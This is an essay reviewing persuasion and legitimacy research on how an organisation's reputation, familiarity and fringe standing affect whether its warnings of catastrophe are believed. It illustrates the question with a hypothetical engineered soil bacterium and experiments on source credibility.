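# How an organisation's size and reputation affect whether its warnings of catastrophe are believed

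## What audiences judge when an organisation warns of catastrophe

Academies of science, government agencies, companies, campaign groups and nonprofits with a handful of staff have warned that technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and, more recently, artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The gravest warnings describe an existential threat, a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Few people who hear such a warning can check it, so whether they believe it depends largely on what they think of the organisation behind it. Social psychologists study that judgement as part of persuasion, and sociologists study the related question of how an organisation comes to be seen as a proper one to speak at all.

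### One warning, three letterheads

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that feeds nitrogen to crops. In a two-page statement, critics argue that the bacterium could spread too widely to be removed, displace the microbes that food plants depend on, and cause a famine from which civilisation might never recover. They ask governments to halt the field trials. Now suppose three different organisations each publish that statement, word for word: a national academy of sciences, a nonprofit of twelve people that almost nobody has heard of, and a group that has predicted a date for the collapse of the world's food supply four times in fifteen years.

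A letterhead is a source cue, which is information about who is speaking, such as a name or title, rather than what they say. Most people would guess that the academy's version does best. The reason is harder to identify because the academy differs from the other two senders in several ways at once.

Size is possibly the least important difference between the doomsday group and the academy, though it is the most obvious. Readers seldom know how many people work for an organisation. Even if the doomsday group had forty thousand members and a bigger budget than the academy, readers would be no more likely to believe its statement.

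Familiarity is whether the audience has heard of the source, whatever it thinks of it. Reputation is what an audience that has heard of the source believes about its quality and record. Most readers have not heard of the nonprofit, so it has no reputation with them, good or bad. People often confuse having no reputation with having a bad one, but the two problems need different remedies. Publicity would help the nonprofit, but for the doomsday group it would only remind people of its four failed predictions.

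Audiences also judge fringe standing. They treat a group or claim as fringe when they place it outside the range of views that established experts and institutions think worth debating, and as mainstream when they place it inside that range. Fringe standing is different from a poor reputation. A government forecasting office with a string of embarrassing errors is still mainstream, and economists will keep debating its forecasts, while they mostly ignore those of a fringe group.

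Claims, as well as groups, can be fringe. A reader who knows nothing about the nonprofit's twelve people can still dismiss civilisation-ending soil bacteria as a fringe idea, like perpetual motion, and think less of the nonprofit for warning about them. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, point out that people reading online often have little information about a source, so they use the text itself, including its spelling and technical vocabulary, to infer how far to trust the writer. A startling warning can therefore make readers trust an unknown sender less than a dull message would.

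### Credibility and legitimacy

Perceived credibility is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). This division goes back to persuasion researchers at Yale in the 1950s. Aristotle had asked for similar qualities in a speaker, plus good will, which some later researchers have restored. Hendriks and colleagues' questionnaire has separate scales for expertise, integrity (honesty, objectivity, keeping to professional standards) and benevolence (good intentions towards other people and society). Integrity and benevolence both affect whether a source will share what it knows, so both can be treated as parts of trustworthiness.

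In disputes over technology, audiences often see a source as expert but not trustworthy, or as trustworthy but not expert. The company that made the bacterium may employ the best microbiologists in the field, but readers will still wonder what it is leaving out. They will doubt that the doomsday group knows anything, even if they think it is sincere. Credibility depends on perceived expertise, so even if the twelve people at the nonprofit are the world's leading specialists in containing engineered microbes, their expertise won't make them more credible to readers who don't know about it.

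For warnings, an organisation's legitimacy is the perception that it is a proper body to speak on a matter. Most scholars start from *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which defines legitimacy as a generalised perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions that some society has constructed. It distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when farmers welcome a body that protects their harvest. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the body does. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people finding the body comprehensible or taking it for granted. National academies have a lot of cognitive legitimacy, while an organisation that exists only to warn of extinction from a single technology has much less, because many people have never encountered anything like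 it.

Suchman later co-wrote a chapter, *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), that drops "desirable" from his definition of legitimacy because the word invites confusion with reputation. The chapter defines legitimacy as an organisation's perceived appropriateness to a social system, and treats reputation as how favourably people regard the organisation. *An Examination of Differences Between Organizational Legitimacy and Organizational Reputation* (Deephouse and Carter, 2005) had similarly described legitimacy as social acceptance that comes from meeting norms and expectations, and reputation as the result of comparing organisations with one another. A food-safety agency can therefore have one of the worst reputations among similar agencies and still be the body everyone expects to issue a recall.

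A body can be legitimate without being expert. A parliamentary committee on agriculture is a proper body to warn the public about the bacterium, even if none of its members could follow the genetics. The nonprofit of containment specialists has the expertise but no standing, because hardly anyone has formed a view of it.

Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four states. People take accepted organisations for granted and have not examined them lately. Proper organisations have been examined recently and approved. Others are debated, and a few are illegitimate, which means that people think they should change radically or cease to exist. An unknown nonprofit fits none of these states well. It may be able to gain some acceptance from a familiar category, since audiences often judge an organisation by the type they take it to be, and the word "Institute" in its name may be enough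 to suggest one. Established organisations can lose acceptance too. Debate often begins when an organisation moves into a new area, so an academy of medicine that warned about software would have to expect people to question why it was commenting on the subject.

In *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, Thaler (2026) uses "propriety" for an individual's own judgement that an organisation is appropriate and "validity" for its legitimacy at the group level. The difference can affect whether a warning is passed on. An official might read the nonprofit's statement and think its staff competent, but still leave the statement out of her briefing because she expects her colleagues to ask who these people are.

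### Why an unprecedented threat throws people back on the source

People rely on sources for nearly everything they know, but they can check warnings of ordinary hazards against experience. When a forecaster warns of a hurricane, residents see whether it arrives, and by the next season they have revised their opinion of the forecaster. They can also remember earlier storms.

A warning of an existential threat cannot be compared with an earlier case, because nobody has lived through the end of civilisation, and feedback on whether it was right is missing or comes too late. If the famine arrives, learning that the critics were right is of little use. If governments halt the trials and no famine follows, people cannot easily tell whether the warning succeeded or was a false alarm, meaning that the danger was absent or far smaller than claimed. The argument is also technical. The case against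 the bacterium might depend on how fast genes pass between soil microbes, and most readers cannot tell a sound estimate from a bad one. According to Hendriks and colleagues, laypeople who cannot judge "what is true" ask "whom to believe" instead, while staying alert to signs that the source is mistaken or has something to gain.

The essay *Who Speaks for Science?* argues that non-specialists should assess the credibility of whoever claims to speak for science, rather than weigh the evidence themselves. It warns that those who try to weigh the evidence are easily misled by imitators of science, who feed them cherry-picked data and encourage them to think they can judge it.

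This advice is good where a settled body of specialists exists, but it helps less with a danger that has no precedent. Microbiologists know bacteria and agronomists know crops, but no profession has a record of predicting civilisational collapse. Readers must therefore decide which expertise is relevant before they can decide who has it. Experts also earn their reputations mostly on questions where mistakes come to light, and no one knows how far a good record on those questions carries over to one where mistakes don't come to light.

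### When people weigh arguments and when they lean on the source

Dual-process accounts of persuasion describe two ways people form an opinion about a message. Social psychologists independently developed two versions, which agree for most purposes.

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people make the effort to understand the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, people apply a simple rule to something easy to notice, often the identity of the source. Chaiken's examples include the rules that experts' statements are usually true and that trustworthy people usually say what they think, which correspond to the two parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. People learn such rules from experience. The rules save effort but are less reliable,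 because a person who uses them will sometimes accept a conclusion that closer reading would have led them to reject, or reject one that it would have led them to accept. When the message is a warning, the second mistake means ignoring a real danger.

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) distinguish a central route to persuasion, through the merits of the arguments, from a peripheral route, through cues such as an expert or attractive source. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the arguments, which can range from not at all to working through every point. Elaboration depends on motivation, which rises with a personal stake in the issue, and on ability, which depends on knowledge, distraction and how easy the message is to understand. As either motivation or ability falls, cues have more influence.

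A commuter who sees the statement about the bacterium on a phone has little reason to study it and may decide whether to believe it from the word "academy" alone. A soil microbiologist can compare the argument with what she already knows. A farmer whose land borders the trial site has every reason to read closely but probably cannot follow the genetics. His case matters most for technical warnings. Petty and Cacioppo observe that even a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to scrutinise a message may have to rely on simple cues such as source credibility. The commuter and the farmer therefore both end up judging the statement by its source, but clearer writing would help only the farmer, who lacks the ability to assess the argument rather than the motivation.

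Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain when people stop thinking about a judgement. Each person wants a certain degree of confidence in it, which the theory calls the sufficiency threshold. People try shortcuts first and think harder only if the shortcuts leave them below that threshold and they are capable of it. Anyone who seriously considers the possibility of human extinction presumably wants more confidence than an organisation's name can provide. If they can't follow the technical argument either, they remain below the threshold, and might settle for the organisation's word, look for more cues, such as who else has signed the warning, or put the whole thing out of mind.

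A source's reputation also influences careful readers. Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that people can scrutinise an argument and rely on cues such as reputation at the same time. Scrutiny can cancel the effect of a good reputation when an argument is plainly weak, but when the argument is ambiguous, reputation can affect how people interpret it. A gap in the data can then look like honest caution from the academy but sloppiness from the doomsday group. This is probably the normal case for warnings of unprecedented danger, because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Chaiken and Ledgerwood contrast their view with Petty and Cacioppo's, which they read as making the two routes mutually exclusive. But Petty and Cacioppo's postulates allow the same variable to act as a simple cue or to bias a person's thinking about the arguments, so the difference seems smaller than Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest.

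People want to be right, but they also want to defend positions they already hold and to get along with others. Chaiken and Ledgerwood argue that these motives affect which shortcut a person uses. A farmer who has put his savings into the bacterium may accept the academy's reassurance on the grounds that experts know best, but reject its warning on the grounds that outsiders can't be trusted. An official who fears ridicule may avoid supporting a warning her colleagues laugh at, whatever she thinks of the argument.

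Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions based on arguments to last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and predict behaviour more reliably than opinions based on cues. People who accepted the warning because of the academy's name might reject it just as readily if another famous body disagreed.

### Four views of what follows

If the nonprofit's statement has no effect, those who think reputation decides belief would say that readers saw an organisation with no reputation and doubted what it said. Those who think small organisations go unheard more than disbelieved would say that hardly anyone saw the statement. Those who think it reasonable to discount unknown messengers would add that people who cannot check a claim are right to give it little weight when the sender has no record. Those who regard "fringe" as a label that rivals apply would look for the scientists, companies or better-placed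 groups who told reporters that the twelve were not worth a call.

Some of these views are compatible, since reputation could decide whether people believe a warning, and people could be right to let it. The clearest factual disagreement is over how much belief changes when only the name on the statement changes, and whether it drops for an unfamiliar name or only for a distrusted one. If people who receive the nonprofit's statement believe it about as readily as the academy's, then obscurity is the main obstacle. Public endorsement from a person or body with a reputation of its own would then work mostly by getting the statement read.

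The case for discounting warnings from obscure and disreputable groups depends on whether such groups have raised more false alarms than established bodies, and on how often established bodies have missed a danger that outsiders had spotted. Those who see "fringe" as a label have to show that groups and claims move between fringe and mainstream while the arguments stay much the same, and that the people who decide what counts as fringe stand to gain from those decisions.

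## The view that reputation decides whether a warning is believed

People who think reputation decides belief expect readers to believe the academy's statement about the soil bacterium and dismiss the doomsday group's identical one. They doubt that stronger evidence or clearer writing would help the doomsday group much, because many readers will stop reading when they see its name. They therefore advise small organisations to build a reputation before sounding the alarm, for instance by publishing in respected journals or hiring well-known scientists. If a group speaks too early, people will first hear of the danger from a source they do not respect, and may keep thinking of it as something only cranks worry about.

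Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have tested the first part of this view by giving people the same text under different names, on subjects from submarines to the minimum wage. The text has usually been more persuasive under the more trusted name. The advice to wait is harder to test, and some of the same experiments are evidence against it.

### Oppenheimer, *Pravda* and the atomic submarine

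Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. They had written an article for each side of each question, using nearly the same facts, and under each article they named a source that most students either trusted or distrusted. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine carried the name of either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey of the class beforehand, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% *Pravda*.

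The students did not know the experiment was about the articles' named sources. They had given their opinions five days earlier in what looked like an unrelated national survey. One of the experimenters then came to the class as a guest lecturer and asked them to read the articles to provide material for a talk. The opinion questions that followed did not mention the sources, so they did not prompt students to side with Oppenheimer or against *Pravda*.

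Sixty-one students attended all the sessions, which gave 244 readings, half of them of articles attributed to a trusted source. The table shows the net change in opinion, which is the percentage of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage after which a student moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
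|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal | Mass-circulation picture magazine | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Building an atomic submarine | Oppenheimer | *Pravda* | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Bulletin of a planning board | Anti-union newspaper columnist | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Effect of television on cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | Film-gossip columnist | 12.9% | 16.7% |
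| All topics | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The submarine article, the closest of the four to a warning about a new technology, produced the widest gap between sources. It made a technical claim about a machine that did not yet exist, and history students had little means of checking it. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, though the difference was only one student. Readers may have thought a film columnist would know about cinemas, or felt able to judge the question for themselves.

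The students took in about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% of factual quiz questions correctly after reading a distrusted source and 84% after a trusted one. But the source's name affected how they judged the reasoning. Among students who had not already agreed with an article, half thought its facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 37% when it was not. This fits Chaiken and Ledgerwood's claim that a source's reputation can influence how people interpret an argument.

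When Hovland and Weiss tested the students again four weeks later, the gap in opinion had almost closed. This was an early case of the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as the reason to doubt its source fades from mind. If warnings in general had the same effect, a poor reputation would delay belief more than prevent it.

### Naming a doubtful source before or after its message

The Yale results cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more believable or *Pravda*'s name made it less so, because every article was attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. Hovland and Weiss suspected that most of the gap came from students rejecting the distrusted sources, but acknowledged that they had no neutral baseline to prove it.

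*The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance* reports four experiments that Greenberg and Miller ran in the 1960s for the US Office of Civil Defense, which wanted to know how to persuade a public that might not trust every official source. Three of the experiments used a message arguing that towns should build their schools underground so that they could double as shelters in a nuclear war.

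In the first experiment, 45 members of a parent-teacher organisation in a small Michigan community read this argument. Twenty-four first read that it came from the sales brochure of a small group of men who had recently been indicted for unethical business practices. The other 21 read it with no source given. On a scale from 8 to 40, where higher scores meant more support for underground schools, the readers who knew about the indictment averaged 23.9 and the others 27.1. Greenberg and Miller call the difference significant, but their test statistic of 1.56 is just below the usual threshold of about 1.64. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a bad reputation made the argument less persuasive.

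The next two experiments varied when readers learned about the source. Seventy-one students at Western Michigan University read an article, attributed to the publicity director of a group promoting natural foods, which argued that constant tooth-brushing could be harmful. Those who learned about the source after reading agreed with the article more than those who learned about it before. Journalism students who edited the underground-schools text showed the same pattern when its author was described as a businessman hoping to sell his services to the school board. The analysis included only 33 of these 95 students, because most of the class did not think badly of the businessman despite what the experimenters had told them.

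In the fourth experiment, members of two more parent-teacher organisations heard a recorded radio interview in favour of underground schools. The announcer introduced the speaker either as a prize-winning professor of nuclear research or as a school pupil who had written a term paper on fallout shelters and whose father hoped to build them. This introduction came at either the start or the end of the tape. A further group answered the questions without hearing the interview.

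Listeners who heard the pupil averaged 25.7 on the same scale, against 20.3 for those who heard no message. This counts against the advice to wait, since a weak messenger with a decent argument did better than silence, and Greenberg and Miller told the civil defence planners so. But listeners who doubted the pupil and knew from the beginning who he was averaged 21.3, barely above those who heard no message. Doubters who learned his identity only at the end averaged 28.0. The professor averaged 30.4 when the announcer named him at the beginning and 27.7 when the announcer named him at the end.

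Those four averages come from only 27 people, whom Greenberg and Miller selected by how they had rated the speaker, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. Still, the advantage of naming a doubtful source late appeared in all three experiments that tested it. Greenberg and Miller think that naming such a source early puts people on guard, so they resist arguments they would otherwise have accepted. Readers who learned about the source late did not rate it significantly higher than the others did, so late naming seems to have worked by letting the argument persuade them first.

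Organisations can seldom get people to read a warning before learning who issued it. A report has its publisher's name on the cover, and journalists usually say early in a story who is raising the alarm. A group with a bad reputation will therefore normally be at a greater disadvantage than if readers learned its name afterwards.

### Why the name matters more when the threat is new

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 sets of results, covering about 4,500 people, from studies that gave the same message a credible or a non-credible source. On average, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely opinions spread within a group) immediately after the message and 0.21 at a later test, typically about two weeks on.

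The average combines very different results for people who already had an opinion on a subject and people who were forming one. Among people who met the message once, the credible source's advantage was 0.27 if they already had an opinion and 0.78 if they had none. Among people with no opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the subject, it was 0.75. If opinions follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.27 means that the average person who heard the credible source was more convinced than about 61% of those who heard the other source. With an advantage of 0.78, that figure is about 78%.

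Kumkale and colleagues attribute the difference to what else people can use to judge a message. Someone with a settled view of capital punishment consults that view when they hear a new argument, and gives less weight to who is making it. Someone who has background knowledge, or has heard the message several times, can form an opinion from its content. People who have none of these rely on the source.

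A warning about a new danger usually reaches people who have no prior opinion about it. The studies that Kumkale and colleagues classed as opinion formation used subjects such as a fictitious product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries, on which nobody could have had a view beforehand. Similarly, hardly anyone had a view on whether nitrogen-fixing bacteria could cause a famine before the critics published their statement, and most readers will see the statement once, if at all. In the two data sets where people had no prior opinion and the subject mattered to them personally, the credible source still had an advantage of 0.73, although people might be expected to think harder when their own lives could be at stake. Both data sets come from a single dissertation with 20 people in each group, so they are weak evidence.

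These figures are the best support for the advice to wait. If readers form an opinion of the bacterium when they hear about it from the doomsday group, the academy's name will count for less with them later. None of the studies tested that sequence, so this is an inference from the averages. It also assumes that first impressions last, and the same meta-analysis suggests that the part of an impression that rests on the source often fades. Among people who had formed an opinion after a single exposure, the credible source's advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.27 by the later test.

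There are two reasons to think the larger figures overstate what most organisations would experience. First, Kumkale and colleagues included only studies in which participants noticed the intended difference in credibility, so the averages describe clear contrasts between good and bad sources. Second, new threats are seldom completely unfamiliar to everyone. A reader who has opposed genetically modified crops for years will quickly form an opinion about the bacterium, whoever issues the warning.

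### Officials who read relabelled policy studies

Students and parents don't decide whether to halt a field trial, and the officials who brief ministers might be less likely than they are to judge a document by its author, since assessing research is part of an official's job. Doberstein (2017) tested this in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* with policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia, Canada.

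The analysts read excerpts from real studies of the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. The studies came from academics, think tanks, and advocacy groups that do research, such as business federations and labour organisations. Half of the analysts saw the true authors. For the other half, Doberstein randomly switched the names but left the text unchanged. Each analyst rated every excerpt on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all", and Doberstein compared the two halves' ratings of the same excerpts.

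Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* gives two of the results of an experiment in which analysts rated the credibility of policy texts, some of which were attributed to a different source. An excerpt from a minimum-wage report by the Fraser Institute, a prolific right-leaning think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts when it appeared under the institute's own name. When analysts thought that academics at the University of Toronto had written it, the odds of their choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. Analysts rated a study by University of Toronto economists very highly under the economists' own names, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when it appeared to come from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

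Changes in odds sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If half of the analysts would otherwise have put a text in one of the two "credible" categories, multiplying the odds by four would raise that share to 80%, and cutting them by 68% would lower it to about 24%. These are still very large effects for a change of name, especially among people who read such documents for a living.

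Overall, analysts found academics the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. Doberstein repeated the experiment with analysts in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern in this larger sample. His conference paper *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016) reports that 701 analysts took part across all four provinces, and describes a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups.

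The Fraser Institute's result is discouraging for a small group with a warning, because the institute was well known to the analysts and this did not help it. But a text that had come last was received much better under a university's name, so a group whose staff hold university posts could gain a good deal by publishing from there. The group would be relying on the university's reputation, much as organisations rely on the reputations of others when they collect endorsements or publicise a consensus message, which tells people what share of experts agree on a claim.

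### Whether ideology explains the penalty

A critic of this view could accept Doberstein's figures but argue that they reflect analysts' distrust of bias rather than the effect of reputation. Both think tanks in his examples have a known political leaning, and he found that analysts gave much less credence to sources they saw as more ideological. The analysts may have rated the Fraser Institute lower because they expected it to oppose minimum wages whatever the evidence. If so, they would have little reason to discount a warning from a small organisation with no political leaning.

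García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, separated the two explanations better than Doberstein could, and measured what officials did as well as what they thought. The study covered 5,678 Spanish municipalities with an interest in tourism. An earlier experiment had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as new photographs and details of local festivals, increased overnight stays by 9%. The advice to make these improvements was cheap to follow and not obviously partisan.

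The researchers left one group of municipalities uninformed and emailed the advice to mayors and councillors in the rest. One group received it from a prominent think tank on the recipients' own side of politics, another from an equally prominent think tank on the opposite side, and a third under the letterhead of a professor at the London School of Economics, which few Spanish councillors would associate with either side. Two more groups received a link to a newspaper article, one from a friendly paper and the other from an opposing paper. The facts and recommendations were the same throughout. Coders who did not know which group a town belonged to checked its Wikipedia page for the recommended changes over the following seven months.

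About 26 in every 1,000 uninformed municipalities made such a change. The figure was 42 among those that heard from a friendly think tank or newspaper, an increase of about 66%, and 29 among those that heard from an opposing one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Among those that received the message on university letterhead, it was 35, an increase of 37%, but this estimate is too imprecise to show that the letterhead was more effective than no message or less effective than a friendly source.

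Officials were about equally likely to click through to the details whichever institution's name they saw, but a follow-up survey suggests that they were less likely to believe an opposing think tank. García-Hombrados and colleagues told local policymakers about a study in *Science* that found that road signs displaying the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents. About 50% of policymakers believed the study when an opposing think tank presented it. The share was 18 percentage points higher when a friendly think tank presented it and 21 points higher when the London School of Economics did.

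The critic is right that an organisation's general prominence cannot explain the result, because the think tanks were prominent on both sides and the same institution could persuade one mayor and not another. But the trial is consistent with the view that reputation matters if reputation differs between audiences, since a conservative think tank has a good reputation with conservatives and a poor one with their opponents. The university shared neither side's politics, yet it did as well in the survey as a politically friendly think tank, which suggests that a reputation for competence and neutrality can win belief from both sides.

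A small organisation that is advised to gain standing therefore has to decide with whom. A nonprofit that recruits prominent environmentalists to warn about the bacterium might gain credibility with one half of a parliament and lose it with the other.

### Size and obscurity

None of these researchers varied the size of an organisation. They would have had to give all readers the same unfamiliar name, but tell some that the organisation had twelve people and others that it had twelve hundred. The institutions in the Spanish trial were all established, and Doberstein's officials rated universities, think tanks and advocacy groups that work in their field. His ranking of academics above think tanks compares types of organisation, and a university department can easily be smaller than a think tank.

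Most of the earlier experiments compared sources with good and bad reputations. Readers had reason to distrust *Pravda* and the indicted salesmen, as they do the doomsday group after its four failed predictions. They have no reason to trust or distrust the nonprofit of containment specialists. Evidence that people discount sources they distrust supports advising an organisation to protect a good reputation, but it cannot show that an organisation must acquire one before anybody will believe it.

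The subjects of the messages are another difficulty. Even underground schools are a modest proposal compared with a claim that civilisation might end, and such a claim can itself make an unknown sender less credible.

Greenberg and Miller handed out one text with no source, which was the closest case in these experiments to an obscure sender. On average, its readers rated the unknown author 5.1 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 5.4 for competence.

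## The view that small organisations go unheard, not disbelieved

Greenberg and Miller's readers gave an unnamed author the benefit of the doubt, and some people think that audiences treat most unknown organisations the same way. On this view, people who read the nonprofit's statement about the soil bacterium would believe it roughly as readily as the academy's. But few will read it, because people with limited time, including editors and officials, choose sources they recognise. Those who hold this view therefore advise the nonprofit to publish now rather than wait, and to spend its money on getting people to read or hear the statement, for instance by paying a popular broadcaster to discuss it.

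Experiments on persuasion give this view some support. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results and found that messages from a credible source were no more persuasive than messages with no source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people take a source to be credible unless something suggests otherwise. A named but unfamiliar organisation is a slightly different case, because readers can draw conclusions from its name.

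### Choosing a source and responding to it

Most experiments on source cues give people a text and measure their reaction, so they cannot show whether anyone would have chosen to read it. In *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, Peterson and Allamong (2022) measured both the choice and the reaction. They ran five experiments within two online surveys of Americans, the first with 6,042 people in early 2021 and the second with 5,068 that summer.

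In each experiment, people first picked the news outlet they would prefer to read from a list of four or five. Regardless of their choice, Peterson and Allamong then randomly assigned them to read an article under a familiar outlet's name, the same article under an unfamiliar outlet's name, or nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the article's subject. The researchers could therefore see how an unfamiliar outlet affected people who would normally have avoided it.

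The familiar outlets were *USA Today* and large newspapers from the reader's state, and 78% of people had heard of the one they were shown. Only 21% had heard of the unfamiliar ones, which were partisan local news sites, invented state newspapers, and the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT. The table shows how far each article moved opinion toward its position, in standard deviations, compared with reading nothing.

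| Subject of the article | Familiar outlet | Unfamiliar outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of state taxes (first survey) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Political gridlock | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| False claims of fraud in the 2020 election | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Criticism of state taxes (second survey) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| The threat of cyberattacks | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All five | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Peterson and Allamong expected familiar outlets to be more persuasive than unfamiliar ones. Familiar outlets had an advantage in the first tax experiment, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Across all five experiments, the results rule out an advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations, whereas Kumkale and colleagues found an average gap of 0.35 between credible and non-credible sources. Inattention does not seem to explain why familiar and unfamiliar outlets were similarly persuasive, since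 74% of readers could pick out the article's source from a list afterwards.

The outlets differed far more in how often people chose them, with familiar outlets picked 38% of the time and unfamiliar ones 14%. When the 86% who had passed over the unfamiliar outlet had to read it, their views shifted by 0.10 standard deviations, the same amount as among those who had picked it.

By a rough calculation, if people had read only what they chose, the familiar outlets would have moved average opinion by 38% of 0.11, or about 0.042, and the unfamiliar ones by 14% of 0.10, or 0.014. Almost all of this threefold difference comes from the choice of what to read.

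Peterson and Allamong offer two reasons why the unknown outlets did so well. One is that people rated them neutrally, at 0.44 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, and often assumed they were politically moderate. The other is that people trusted the familiar outlets only a little more, at 0.51. The share of Americans who believed all or most of what *USA Today* reported fell from 72% in 1986 to 48% in 2012. If the second reason is important, an unknown organisation can expect to match a newspaper, but perhaps not a body the public trusts more than newspapers, as it may trust a national academy.

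### Adverts from groups that nobody has heard of

Unknown sponsors have sometimes done better than known ones in experiments on election adverts. In one experiment that Peterson and Allamong cite, students and other adults watched adverts that differed only in the sponsor named at the end. The advert was more persuasive when it came from an unknown group than when it came from the candidate or from the National Rifle Association, a famous American gun-rights group. The unknown group was more persuasive because viewers saw it as more credible.

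Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, used a fictional attack advert and found the same advantage over candidates. They then tested the effect of telling viewers who had paid for the advert. Some viewers saw the donors named in the advert itself and others in a news report. After disclosure, the group's attack was only as effective as the candidate's. Groups that relied on small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones, although people might be expected to find small donors more reassuring.

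In a similar experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (abstract on Election Law Blog), people supported the attacked candidate more after they read who had funded the unknown group behind the advert.

These results suggest that viewers gave the unknown groups credit for having no obvious motive. Viewers know that a candidate who attacks a rival wants to win, but they could not tell what the group wanted until they saw its donors. The groups seem to understand this. According to *Reading the Fine Print*, a study of disclosure in issue advertising, they often choose names that suggest a grassroots movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes".

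A nonprofit with a warning could benefit in the same way against a company with a product to sell. But the nonprofit might lose that benefit after a news story about its funding, particularly if the money came from a rival fertiliser manufacturer or from one wealthy person with strong opinions about biotechnology.

### Giving an invented outlet a reputation

Most of the outlets that Peterson and Allamong compared were real, and their differing histories could have affected readers in ways besides familiarity. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news site, "24hr Nation", and giving it a reputation. In autumn 2020 they showed its logo to 2,497 Americans. One group read that the site's editors had won a prize for independent journalism. Another read that its owners had won an "Ignoble Press Award", and a third saw only the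 name and logo. In a second session, the first two groups also read a report from an invented ratings service that either praised or condemned the site's standards.

People who read that the site was bad trusted it 0.55 points less on a five-point scale than people who knew only its name, and about half of this effect remained roughly six days later.

In the second session, some people read an opinion article from the site in favour of short-time work, under which employers cut hours and the state makes up part of the lost pay. Few Americans had a settled view of the policy. The article had no measurable effect straight away, but at the start of the next session its readers were 0.19 points more favourable to the policy, on a five-point scale, than people who had read about hiking instead. Whether the site had a good reputation, a bad one or none made no measurable difference at either time,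 though Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

The third session, which 1,635 people completed, covered gun control and trade tariffs, and its results were less favourable to unknown sources. The site's conservative articles seemed to move people who knew nothing about the site slightly away from the articles' position, by 0.22 points on guns and 0.18 on tariffs. The same articles moved people who had read praise for the site towards that position, by 0.34 and 0.38 points. After the researchers adjusted for people's other characteristics, the result for tariffs was still statistically significant, but the result for guns was not.

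The tariff article did somewhat better even among people who had read that the site was bad. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that any description, good or bad, may have made the site more familiar. If so, familiarity itself can affect persuasion on subjects where people have already taken sides. People might consider a warning about the bacterium neutrally while few of them have an opinion on it, but more suspiciously after political parties have adopted positions.

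### Whether distrust wears off

Reaching people might help even an organisation they distrust, if they later remember the argument and forget why they doubted it. Researchers first noticed this sleeper effect during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film seemed to influence American soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and Weiss saw signs of it too, but their students could still name the distrusted sources when asked. They concluded that the effect can occur when people still remember a source but no longer connect it with the claim.

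*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In a long series of experiments, the effect appeared mostly when people learned about the source after the message. The paper's explanation is that the argument and the reason to doubt it both fade, but whichever came first fades more slowly.

In Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the average effect is small. Over a typical interval of two to three weeks, people who had heard a message from a doubtful source became more favourable to it by 0.08 standard deviations. But people who had heard no message moved by the same amount in the same direction, so the change can't be attributed to the message. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 over the same period, which accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between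 credible and doubtful sources.

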